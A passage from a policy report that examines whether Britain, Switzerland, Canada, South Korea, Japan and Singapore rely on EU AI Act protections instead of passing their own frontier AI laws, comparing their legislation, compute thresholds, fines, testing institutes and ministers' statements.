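| Others will do it | The EU repeals or weakens its rules | No minister in the statements and debates considered here |
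| We cannot do it alone | The United States and others agree to similar rules | Reynolds; Narayan and Burnham in milder forms |
| We would lose access | Developers and Washington promise not to cut Britain off | Reynolds; officials, according to the Guardian |

In the June debate three peers brought up EU regulation, and none described it as a protection for Britain. Baroness Alexander said that the government fears impeding growth and points to Europe as a warning. Baroness Uddin praised the EU for acting more decisively, and Lord Young of Acton said the EU puts safety too far above liberty and innovation. Baroness Lloyd never claimed that the AI Act already covers the firms, even when Lord Harper pressed her for a reason. Narayan's written statement in October does not mention EU rules either.

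Ministers' silence is only weak evidence. Civil servants might have been franker in an official impact assessment, because calculating a bill's benefits requires them to ask what developers would do without it. But the government never introduced its frontier AI bill, so they had nothing to assess.

Reynolds's position that "we cannot do it alone" is close to the opposite of free-riding, because he wants to wait until more governments act. If he had been counting on the EU, he would hardly have spoken as though Britain would be alone. Burnham's plan to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 fits this explanation, as does Narayan's remark in his October speech that one country cannot deal with these problems. The explanation would be more convincing if ministers said which countries' agreement would be enough.

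### Whether Britain would lose access

"Access" is used in two senses. Reynolds meant whether British companies and public bodies can use the newest models. Constantin also cites a Guardian report that officials feared AISI could lose its pre-release access to American models if a new regulator were created. A developer would lose almost nothing by ending this early testing, whereas it would lose customers by leaving the British market.

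A developer would have little commercial reason to leave Britain over a law like the EU's. Suppose, using invented figures, that it earns £300 million a year there and would spend £3 million complying with a second regulator that asked for the same tests and documents as the first. By leaving, it would give up a hundred times what it saved. It might still leave to discourage other countries from passing similar laws, but a threat to do so would be more credible if firms had already left the EU, which is a bigger market and regulated them first.

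Firms have not done so, and most large American developers signed the EU's Code of Practice. Smith argues that regulation already slows British access, citing the Centre for the Governance of AI's study of late and missing releases. But the gap between Britain and the EU in that study is only about 15 models over eight years, and Britain had its own delays despite having no frontier AI law.

Firms may yet react differently to an actual fine, but so far what developers have done in the EU gives Reynolds little support.

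The threat from Washington is more serious. In September 2026 the White House ordered American companies to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials, and Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. Citing the Telegraph, Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the Trump administration restored AISI's access in October after Narayan had lobbied privately. In a statement, Narayan said only that Britain had worked with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access".

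British officials have good reason to fear losing early access, because they recently lost it. But Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so having no law did not protect them. It did not protect ordinary users either. The American export order in June cut off two Anthropic models in Britain as well as in the EU, which did have such a law. Washington might still treat a country with a law more harshly, and a minister who has only just won back AISI's access could reasonably hesitate to take that risk.

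The committee instead concludes from the same dependence that a legal right to access would be safer than voluntary access, which can disappear within a month. This holds when the developer is the one refusing. But if the White House forbids an American company to share a model, the company would have to disobey either American orders or British law, and it would probably obey the American government, which can close its headquarters. A law could at least let Britain keep an untested model off its own market, though British users would then lose access by Britain's choice.

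### Applying the five tests

The reasons ministers have given suggest that they were not free-riding on EU regulation, and on the whole so does the timing. EU negotiators agreed the duties for frontier models in December 2023, and Labour still promised its own six months later. The retreat from that promise began in early 2025, just after Trump took office and before any of the EU duties applied. Ministers could have been relying on duties they knew were coming, but free-riding does not easily explain why they asked Parliament for new powers in October 2026, only weeks after the Commission had gained the power to enforce the EU's duties. By then the summer's incidents had frightened ministers, which would also fit the NATO evidence that governments free-ride less when they feel threatened.

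British legislation leaves the largest gaps where EU rules probably protect outsiders best. Ministers have banned AI tools that undress people in photographs and have asked 19 regulators for plans on AI in their sectors, yet no statute deals with a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. A free rider would be expected to legislate this way, and so would a government that feels able to control British regulators but not OpenAI. The state's testing work follows a different pattern, because AISI studies dangers such as help with biological weapons in the models themselves.

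Size explains little about Britain's behaviour. Britain has about 69 million people, and in the worked model it would stop all effort of its own once 15% of the EU's protection reached it. It has not stopped, and AISI alone has more than 100 technical specialists. Britain's market is also large enough that the excuse of having no leverage is less persuasive than it would be from Switzerland.

The steps the government took instead of legislating suggest mixed motives. Some look like competition for investment, such as the special zones for AI development and a bill that would let businesses test new products under relaxed rules. Others protect Britain by strengthening possible targets of attack. For example, two pilot programmes used AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in government software. This makes sense for a state that cannot change the models themselves, but it brings other countries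 little benefit.

AISI's work benefits other countries. Baroness Lloyd told peers that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of AISI's findings. If the companies made those changes to the models themselves, people in France and Germany probably gained as much as people in Britain. Britain therefore contributes to frontier AI safety through testing, though almost nothing through binding rules.

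The EU's AI Act may have made it easier to drop the bill by making delay look less risky. If so, repealing the Act would show how much that mattered. Labour might face stronger calls to keep its promise, but Reynolds's objections would remain, and Britain would have one fewer ally in any dispute with Washington. Britain would most likely spend more on testing and still have no frontier AI law.

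## Switzerland and Canada

Switzerland and Canada are smaller markets than Britain, and each depends on a much larger economy next door. Switzerland's main market for AI products is the EU, which regulates frontier developers. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, which has no federal statute on frontier models. If strict rules next door lead a government to regulate less, the effect should be easier to see in Switzerland than in Canada.

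### Switzerland's choice

On 12 February 2025 Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and not to follow the EU's AI Act. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Switzerland chaired the negotiations on the convention, in which 57 countries took part.

The convention commits governments to protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law wherever AI is in use. It applies directly to public bodies, but each government may decide how to deal with companies. It excludes defence and most research and development, and governments can choose whether to apply it to national security. A country could therefore honour the convention without requiring any developer to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

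The Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) is coordinating part of the work. According to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the draft law will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Most changes are to be as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights. Alongside the law, the government plans voluntary measures such as industry standards. One early result is a guide that gives companies ready-made text, at three levels of detail, for writing their own AI codes of conduct.

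The law is behind schedule. *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, a briefing from Bern University of Applied Sciences, gives the end of 2026 as the original deadline for a consultation draft, but OFCOM now schedules the consultation for spring 2027. Parliament must then debate the bill, and opponents can demand a referendum on the convention, so the rules are unlikely to apply before about 2029.

A few months' delay is weak evidence of free-riding, but an expected law can hold up other proposals. In May 2025 the National Council, the lower house, rejected a motion for rules on deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or recordings of people). datenrecht.ch, a Swiss data law site, reports that the government had pointed to the Swiss draft then due at the end of 2026. The government had also argued that even abroad only the draft AI Act had a specific rule on deepfakes. It was arguing for waiting, since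 it did not suggest that the EU's rule would protect anyone in Switzerland.

### The three options

The Federal Council based its choice on BAKOM's *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), a report it had commissioned in November 2023. In it, officials judged each option by whether it would strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, protect fundamental rights (including economic freedom) and increase public trust in AI.

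| Option | What Switzerland would do | What it would ask of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | Amend laws sector by sector, with no central coordination | Whatever each sector's law requires |
| Ratify the convention | Add general rules on matters such as transparency and risk assessment | Few duties in a minimal version, nearly as many as for public bodies in a fuller one |
| Ratify the convention and follow the AI Act | Also regulate AI systems as products, sorted by risk | Duties much like those in the EU |

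BAKOM did not recommend one option outright, but it was clearly sceptical of continuing as before. It thought that approach would struggle to meet the three goals and could leave gaps and contradictions between sectors. BAKOM had surveyed 66 federal bodies, and most of the 41 that answered also thought a purely sectoral approach would not be enough.

The third option would have given Switzerland about as much AI regulation as an EU country. BAKOM warned that this might restrict businesses and create new trade barriers for products from non-EU countries without similar rules. Companies that already sold in the EU would probably face no extra costs, because they had to comply with the AI Act anyway. The cost would fall on companies that sold AI products only in Switzerland, and BAKOM could not estimate how many there would be.

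The officials did not consider the narrower option of copying only the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Those duties would bind a few foreign developers that already comply with them in the EU. Swiss start-ups would be little affected, so the main objection to the third option, that it would burden the Swiss economy, would hardly apply. Switzerland would still need staff to supervise the developers, and a developer might refuse to deal with another regulator for such a small market.

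### Whether Switzerland counted on EU protection

BAKOM's report informed a decision not to copy the EU's law, and it discusses that law at length. An official might admit to free-riding in an internal document like this, but the report never describes EU rules as protection for people living in Switzerland.

BAKOM treats the AI Act mainly as a trade matter. Swiss companies must comply with it if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people there use the systems' output. They also need to avoid new obstacles to their exports. BAKOM refers to Swiss law and the convention when it discusses the risks to people in Switzerland.

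BAKOM warned that the first option, continuing as before, might not protect fundamental rights sufficiently or in time. It didn't add that the AI Act would make the same products safer anyway because their makers also sold them in Germany. An official who was counting on the Act would have made that argument, which would have strengthened the case for the first and cheapest option.

Officials probably did not think of the AI Act in this way. They may have found the idea too obvious or too embarrassing to write down, but they were frank about other unflattering facts, including that Switzerland, unlike most of the 20 countries they had studied, had no national AI strategy.

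They could hardly have relied on its frontier rules, because they barely considered frontier risks. BAKOM excluded several subjects from the report, including *Sicherheit*, which means both safety and security. In a short passage on general-purpose models, it said that they carry more risks and that Swiss providers should take this into account. It did not consider what an American model might do to Swiss residents. A companion study, the Bundesamt für Justiz's *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), covers the EU's duties for models with systemic risk in only about two of its 184 pages.

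Switzerland has providers of general-purpose models. In September 2025, the federal technology institutes ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token puts its training compute at about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is well above the threshold for the AI Act's lower tier but below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for presumed systemic risk. Even if Switzerland had copied the Act's frontier duties, they would not yet have applied to its best-known model on this measure.

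### Waiting for the EU to go first

Business groups did want Switzerland to benefit from the EU's work, by learning from how the AI Act worked in practice. BAKOM reports that many of those it consulted advised against rushing and wanted to see how EU countries implemented the Act. Some also asked for no "Swiss Finish", meaning Swiss rules that contradicted the EU's or went further. economiesuisse, the main business federation, argues that Switzerland can learn from the EU's experience. It finds some of the Act's ideas inspiring but rejects the Act as a template, and it wants Swiss rules to remain compatible with those of important trading partners.

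A country that waits in this way lets the EU test the rules first. If the Act's reporting duties turn out to be useless, Switzerland can leave them out of its own law without having tried them. The EU's experience is a public good that Switzerland does nothing to produce. But waiting is not regulatory free-riding as defined here, because Switzerland hopes to gain information, not protection. Waiting also makes sense only if Switzerland eventually uses what it has learned. A country that relied on the EU for protection would have no such reason to legislate later.

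The request for no "Swiss Finish" is similarly ambiguous. It rules out Swiss rules stricter than the EU's but would allow identical ones. A company that sells in both markets may simply want one set of requirements. That would be an argument for Switzerland to copy the EU's safety duties for frontier developers word for word.

Critics of the delay blame lobbying. In *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*, an interview by Heimann for the news site Watson, Angela Müller, a prominent advocate of AI regulation, calls the delay the result of intensive lobbying. That would explain a weak law even if the government were not relying on the EU, since a company that dislikes regulation has reason to oppose it whether or not the EU regulates. The AI Act may still make the lobbying more effective, if ministers find it easier to accept delay when the largest developers already face rules elsewhere.

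### Twelve of twenty product sectors

On trade, officials were most concerned about an agreement under which Switzerland and the EU recognise each other's product checks. An independent body may have to confirm that a lift or a pressure vessel meets the safety rules before the manufacturer can sell it. Where the agreement applies, a Swiss body can do this for both the Swiss and EU markets. BAKOM estimates that the agreement covers about two-thirds, by value, of trade in industrial products between the two.

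The AI Act affects 12 of the agreement's 20 product sectors, including machinery, toys, medical devices and cable cars. If a product in one of them contains high-risk AI, its maker will need a further check under the AI Act by a body in the EU, because the agreement does not cover the Act. The maker will also have to appoint a representative in the EU for the AI part. BAKOM expected these requirements to begin in August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed them to August 2028.

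The one-year delay may help Switzerland by shortening the period in which Swiss manufacturers would need two checks. BAKOM thought the agreement could be extended to AI only after a wider package of treaties with the EU had come into force, which it did not expect before 2028, though the negotiations may take longer.

Copying the AI Act would not solve the problem by itself, as medical device manufacturers had already discovered. Switzerland adopted rules equivalent to the EU's new medical device regulation, but the EU refused to update the recognition agreement because talks on their broader relationship had made too little progress. Since May 2021, Swiss manufacturers have needed to get their devices checked in the EU and appoint a representative there. A Swiss minister could reasonably conclude that copying an EU law imposes costs immediately but brings benefits only if the EU agrees.

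None of this directly affects frontier safety. The AI Act does not require an outside body to check a general-purpose model before it goes on sale, so there is no certificate for Switzerland and the EU to recognise. An agreement that gave Switzerland everything it wanted for products such as lifts and toys would not give it access to OpenAI's reports to the AI Office.

### Parliament asks about severe risks

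Frontier risks reached Swiss politics in 2026, partly because Geneva will host the next world AI summit in June 2027. At a July meeting in Geneva, Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, supported international rules on AI but wanted them as lean as possible, according to *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026).

Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026) reported in early October that National Council members from every parliamentary group were calling for the summit to focus on global AI risks. Thirty members of the two chambers also formed a group on AI, according to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026).

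Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, went further and submitted a motion with 14 co-signatories. It would instruct the government to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty to control the severe risks of especially capable AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the government opposed the motion in November, though it shared part of the aim. Later that month, Gerhard Andrey, another National Council member, wrote in *Parldigi direkt* that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo (Andrey, 2026).

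The government's position matters because a treaty is the obvious remedy for a country with little power over developers. Switzerland cannot make Google submit to Swiss inspectors, but it has experience hosting negotiations and chaired those on the convention. If weakness were its main reason for having no frontier rules, it would probably welcome a treaty that other countries helped to enforce. But ministers may oppose the motion for other reasons. They may think that the United States would never sign a binding treaty, or that a host should not commit to one outcome before talks begin.

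Swiss politicians have been more willing to act on harms to individuals. *Nationalrat fordert Massnahmen gegen sexualisierte KI-Deepfakes* (Netzwoche, 2026) reports that the National Council called in June 2026 for a law requiring AI providers to stop their models from producing sexualised deepfakes, and for a body to check compliance. The EU was further ahead, and its ban on such tools began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission. Developers can cheaply block such images in the EU while allowing them in Switzerland. The EU ban therefore gives Swiss residents little assurance, so even a country that free-rides on EU rules would want its own law in this case.

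### Canada's lost bill

Canada had gone much further than Switzerland towards a law of its own. In June 2022 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. The act would have covered "high-impact" systems, which the government would define later. Those responsible for them would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased results, monitor the systems and publish descriptions of them. The minister could have ordered them to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

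The penalties were comparable to the EU's. A company that failed in these duties could be fined up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. For the most serious offences, such as knowingly making available a system likely to cause serious harm, the limit was C$25 million or 5%.

The original text had no separate rules for general-purpose models because ChatGPT did not yet exist. In November 2023 Champagne proposed amendments that would have added such rules and brought the bill closer to the EU's draft AI Act. They would have required developers to assess and mitigate a general-purpose system's risks before making it available. The federal budget of April 2024 set aside C$5.1 million for the office that would enforce the law.

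Critics complained that the government had consulted too little before introducing the bill and had left too much to later regulations. They also objected that the official responsible for enforcement would work inside the ministry that promoted the AI industry. A parliamentary committee was still reviewing the privacy part when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and the parliamentary session ended, so the bill lapsed along with all other unfinished government bills.

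The bill therefore died by an accident of Canadian politics, and its death is not evidence of Canada's view of the EU. The decision not to reintroduce it is better evidence. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said the following month that the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and should concentrate on the economic benefits. He pointed out that the United States and China did not want to accept constraints, and he has argued that Canada would be wasting its effort by regulating alone. A national AI strategy followed in June 2026, while separate bills dealt with privacy and online safety.

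### What "alone" means

Solomon's mention of the United States and China suggests that, like Reynolds in Britain, he thought a law would be futile unless others joined in. He would have had a reason to free-ride if he had thought instead that somebody else had already done the work.

If so, he was ignoring the EU. In June 2025, the EU's duties for frontier developers were due to apply within two months, and South Korea had passed an AI law. A Canadian law would have added one country to a group of almost 30. The argument makes sense only if "alone" means ahead of the United States.

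A Canadian minister has good reasons to think mainly of the United States. The two countries compete for the same researchers, and a start-up in Toronto can move to New York fairly easily. Canada also has its own developer to protect, Cohere, which trains large language models. The 2024 budget gave C$5.1 million to enforcement and C$2 billion to computing power, and later that year the government promised Cohere up to C$240 million from the computing programme.

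US retaliation is another concern. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on large digital companies, most of them American, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. An AI law with fines based on worldwide revenue might have drawn a similar response. A promise from Washington could remove the fear of tariffs, but companies might still prefer to invest in a country with fewer rules.

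Cohere has signed the EU's Code of Practice, although its home government in Canada requires nothing similar. A Canadian law with the same content would have placed little extra burden on the company. That weakens the argument that such a law would drive companies away, though it might still deter a start-up that does not sell in Europe.

### A strict neighbour and a lax one

The worked model with two governments can show why these explanations are hard to tell apart. In that model, a government's best effort is *b / c − s × y*. A strict neighbour lowers that effort by increasing *s × y*, the protection that arrives from abroad. A lax neighbour can also lower it by increasing *c*, the cost of each unit of effort, because each new rule may drive some investment across the border.

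If *b* is proportional to population and the EU's is 10, Canada's is about 0.9, since it has about 41 million people. With no foreign protection and a unit cost of 1, Canada would supply 0.9 units of effort. If 5% of the EU's 10 units reach Canadians, Canada's effort falls to about 0.4. It also falls to 0.4 if no EU protection reaches Canada and competition with the United States raises the unit cost to 2.25.

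| Event | Effort if Canada relies on the EU | Effort if Canada competes with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The EU repeals its rules | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The United States adopts strict rules | 0.4 or less | 0.9 |

The two explanations predict opposite responses, which recent events allow us to test roughly. In late 2023 both large neighbours were becoming stricter. President Biden's executive order in October required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and EU negotiators agreed on duties for frontier models in December. Canada also became stricter, proposing to add general-purpose systems to its bill. When the neighbours diverged in 2025, with Trump revoking Biden's order in January and the EU's duties beginning to apply in August, Canada followed the United States.

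Canada budgeted for enforcement of its own bill in 2024, when the EU's AI Act became certain. A government that relied on the EU should have lost interest in its bill at that point. Canada's choice fits competition, or fear of retaliation, much better than free-riding. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from one country over three years. Canada also changed its prime minister in 2025, and Mark Carney's government might have dropped the bill whatever the neighbours did.

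Canadians also receive some protection from California's law and from US federal testing. Solomon's remarks don't suggest that he is relying on California for safety, though a Canadian minister could do so while competing with Texas for data centres.

### The five tests

Neither government has cited reliance on the EU as a reason for doing less. The evidence is stronger for Switzerland because it includes an official comparison of the options as well as speeches. For Canada, the best evidence of the government's thinking is Solomon's remark about regulating alone, which concerns the US and China rather than the EU.

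Timing counts against free-riding in Switzerland too. In 2019, more than a year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a working group of federal departments concluded that existing law was broadly sufficient. Switzerland therefore had no planned frontier law to abandon when the EU acted. The Act may even have led Switzerland to do more. The Bundesamt für Justiz, the federal justice office, names new international texts, including the Act, among the reasons for reconsidering the question, and without those texts Switzerland might not be drafting an AI law.

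Both countries look more like free riders when judged by the strength of spillovers. The Swiss draft deals with transparency and discrimination, and Canada has turned to privacy and online safety, which are the areas where EU rules protect outsiders least. Neither government requires developers to test whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, where the spillover is probably strongest. As in Britain, the reason may only be that local harms are easier to control. Swiss officials excluded safety from their report at the start, rather than weighing frontier risks and then deciding to leave them to the EU.

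Their size makes free-riding tempting and gives both governments a valid excuse for not regulating foreign developers, but it does not explain a failure to contribute money. Canada at least pays for an AI safety institute. Switzerland has done less. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) notes that the federal administration dropped two planned measures from its AI strategy because it had only two million francs for them. Earlier in the year it had budgeted 57 million francs for outside data and AI services, so the shortage has more to do with its priorities than with a lack of money.

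What the two governments did instead is mixed evidence of free-riding. Switzerland has worked on a human rights treaty, voluntary codes and a summit. The treaty work contributes to international rules, though not to frontier safety. Canada comes closer to fitting the free-riding pattern, because it had a bill and a budget for enforcing it, and replaced neither with binding duties on frontier developers after the EU had acted. But it also spent several hundred times as much on computing power as it had planned to spend on enforcement, as one would expect of a government trying to keep AI companies at home.

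## Japan, South Korea, Singapore and other Asian governments

South Korea has a binding law with safety duties for the largest models, while Japan has a law without penalties and Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and testing software. The expectation of EU protection does not explain this difference, because it would have given all three governments the same reason to hold back. People in the three countries use much the same American models, whose developers must all comply with the EU's AI Act.

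Asian governments were already diverging in how they regulated AI before the EU's duties for frontier developers began to apply. BAKOM's *Analyse der Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz in verschiedenen Ländern und Weltregionen* (2024), a Swiss government survey of 20 countries, found that no approach clearly prevailed. It listed Japan and Singapore among the countries that gave companies only guidelines, while South Korea was far along with a binding law.

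### South Korea's duties for the largest models

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act largely promotes industry. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists 17 articles on AI technology and industry, and ten on ethics and trust. Only one of those ten, Article 32, sets safety duties for systems trained with very large amounts of computing power.

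According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout such a system's life. They must also have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and must send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

A government decree determines which systems this covers. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, lists the criteria as training compute above 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), officials said they had followed the American standard and noted that the EU's was lower.

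When the law took effect, the government believed that no model in the world met the criteria (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). That was already doubtful for compute, because the research group Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in early 2025, used several times 10^26 FLOP. The leading models of late 2026 have very probably passed the compute threshold too, so whether they meet the criteria depends mainly on how the ministry interprets the other two.

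### Foreign firms, representatives and fines

The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korea's market or users. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks it may reach further than the EU's law, because an indirect effect on the Korean market might be enough for it to apply.

A foreign AI company without an address or office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of four conditions:

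- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million).
- Its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won.
- It had an average of at least a million Korean users a day in the last three months of the year.
- The ministry has fined it for ignoring an order to stop or correct a violation.

In *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, the lawyer 이 (2026) explains that the representative submits the safety results required by Article 32 and handles some paperwork for "high-impact" AI, the law's category for sensitive uses such as health care and hiring. If the representative breaks the law in doing so, the company is liable.

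In September 2025 the ministry said that OpenAI and Google would have to appoint local representatives, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. By August 2026 only Anthropic had registered one, ZDNet Korea reported. The ministry said it was already in contact with the other foreign companies but that they could no longer put off formal compliance. It planned to meet them before the end of the year. OpenAI and Google may argue that the duty does not apply to them because both have offices in Korea.

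South Korea's fine for failing to appoint a representative is 20 million won (about $13,500), even for repeat offences. Hiring a Seoul law firm as the representative could easily cost more. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, and a developer that neglects its safety duties is fined only if it then ignores a corrective order. The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in turnover roughly 30,000 times that maximum.

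The ministry is deferring investigations and even these fines for at least the first year, until January 2027, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human rights violations. Officials have said they may extend this grace period, depending on international standards and market conditions. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business considers Korea's law a useful reference for other countries. Because the company has to obey the law, its praise suggests that the law is not very burdensome.

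The ministry's strongest powers are to inspect a company's premises, demand data and order it to stop a violation. Korea has shown it can act against a foreign developer. In February 2025 its privacy regulator announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible breaches of privacy law.

Korean politicians disagree about whether to go further. Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act in about six weeks in the summer of 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026). One bill would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argued that the current law lacks a proper system for managing them.

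The government's National AI Strategy Committee took a more cautious approach in November. According to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*, the committee decided to amend existing laws before writing new ones, and to clarify companies' duties rather than add to them. It made an exception for cases where misuse of AI endangers people's lives or rights and existing law cannot deal with it. The committee also set up a task force on superintelligence, which must propose ten additions to the national AI plan by June 2027.

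### What Korean officials said about the EU

When the Act passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) said that leading countries were preparing rules that favoured themselves, citing President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act. It hoped the Korean law would remove uncertainty for companies, encourage investment and help Korea become one of the world's top three AI powers.

A year later, in the draft decree, the ministry noted that the EU's AI Act also exempts national security, but it chose the American compute threshold. Neither announcement describes the AI Act as a protection for Koreans. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national plan for 2026 to 2028, opens by comparing Korea's ambitions with American and Chinese plans, without mentioning the EU.

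Korea also had domestic reasons to legislate. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, said in January 2026 that the goal was for people to use AI "with a sense of trust". Sexual deepfakes had made trust in AI a sensitive subject. The International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* cites research by the company Security Hero, which found that 53% of the people shown in deepfake pornography were Korean.

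### Whether Korea copied the EU

The timing of South Korea's AI law is evidence against free-riding, because a free-riding government would have lost interest in legislating once the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. South Korean lawmakers introduced their first AI bill in July 2020, nine months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The bill stalled, partly because critics thought it favoured industry over citizens. In November 2024, the National Assembly merged 19 bills into one, which it passed a month later.

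South Korea's AI Basic Act could still be an example of the de jure Brussels effect. Kang finds similarities to both the EU's AI Act and Canada's lapsed bill. 양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, says the law combines the European emphasis on rights with the American emphasis on industry, but gives more weight to industry.

The parts of Korea's law that matter most for frontier developers draw less on the EU than these comparisons suggest. The compute threshold comes from the United States. The domestic representative resembles the one the EU requires, but 이 points out that Korea's telecommunications and privacy laws had already used this requirement for years. Korea also left out the EU's list of prohibited uses.

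EU law probably made South Korea's law cheaper for companies to follow. Any model above South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is also above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so a developer that sells it in both places must already assess its risks for the European Commission. Complying with Article 32 of South Korea's law would mostly mean adapting and translating existing documents.

In return, Korean officials get information and powers that the AI Act does not give them. A developer's full safety report to the AI Office is confidential, but Korea can now demand results directly and order changes. This makes sense for a government that expects some protection from EU rules, but not enough.

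The Act is strong evidence that the prospect of EU protection did not stop Korea from legislating. It is much weaker evidence that Korea contributes a great deal to frontier safety, because Korea has barely begun to enforce the law.

If ministers extend the grace period when the first year ends and cite the Commission's existing supervision of the same developers, that would suggest free-riding. If they extend it after American complaints, fear of retaliation would be the more likely explanation. Such complaints are plausible because Korea promised the United States in November 2025 that its digital regulation would not discriminate against American companies.

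### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed a law to promote the development and use of AI in May 2025. The law set up a headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to write a national AI plan. Companies must cooperate with government policy, but the law does not specify what they must do to make a model safe. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give companies guidance or advice, but it cannot fine them under this law. Other laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply.

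The government's main argument was that Japan was falling behind. A 2024 white paper found that only 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. Officials also acknowledged that many Japanese people were anxious about AI. In February 2025, a government expert group concluded that companies' own efforts should come first and binding rules should cover only what those efforts could not be expected to achieve.

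The experts studied the AI Act along with other foreign laws and wanted Japan's system to be compatible with international rules. They treated the Act as one approach among several, and as a practical matter for companies operating across borders. Ministers presented Japan's mixture of promotion and voluntary safeguards as a possible model for other countries. This looks more like disagreement with the EU over what the rules should be than reliance on the EU's rules. There is no clear sign that Japanese officials thought the Act protected people in Japan.

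In February 2024 a group of lawmakers from Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party drafted a stricter law for developers of the most advanced models. It would have legally required them, under threat of penalties, to do what American companies had voluntarily promised the White House in 2023, such as testing models and protecting their weights.

The sequence is compatible with free-riding, because EU negotiators agreed on similar duties two months before the Japanese lawmakers' draft appeared, and Japan then left those duties out of its law. But the lawmakers proposed the duties after the EU agreement, so the prospect of EU protection had not deterred them. Their draft was also never a government bill with a budget. By the time the cabinet approved its own bill in February 2025, Donald Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI and California's governor had vetoed a strict state AI bill.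 Japan may instead have followed the United States, as Canada did.

Japan also led the G7 talks that produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now publishes companies' reports on how they follow the code. Anyone can read these reports, including officials in Brussels, though no government can punish a company for a poor one.

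### Singapore's voluntary frameworks and testing tools

Singapore has no general AI law. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) gives advice in nine areas, including testing, incident reporting and security. In January 2026 the government added a framework for AI agents, which can take actions such as making payments. Companies don't have to follow either framework.

The government also provides software that companies can use to test their own products. AI Verify, launched in 2022, combines technical tests with questions about how a company manages its system. It was designed for older kinds of AI, such as a program that decides who gets a loan. Project Moonshot, launched in 2024, is for products built on large language models. It tests a model with standard sets of questions and helps testers look for prompts that cause unwanted outputs.

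Both tools are open-source, so a company in Germany can use them without paying Singapore. They are public goods, but they are mostly useful for checking finished products. A bank can use them to find out whether its chatbot gives customers bad advice, which is much easier than finding out whether the underlying model could help someone build a biological weapon.

A Singaporean official said in June 2023 that the country was not considering AI regulation for the time being and wanted to learn how people used the technology first. EU negotiators agreed on the duties for frontier developers six months later, so Singapore was already waiting before it could rely on those duties.

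When Singaporean officials mention Europe, they are usually talking about compatibility. They describe the principles behind AI Verify as consistent with those of the EU and the OECD, which matters to exporters. In effect, they treat EU rules as a trade concern and partly as a source of ideas.

Singapore does pass binding laws against harms it can control locally. In 2024 it banned deepfakes of candidates during elections. As in Britain and Switzerland, this pattern could reflect free-riding, but it could also reflect a lack of power over foreign developers. Singapore, a city-state of six million people, has even less of that power than those two countries.

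### Taiwan, Vietnam and India

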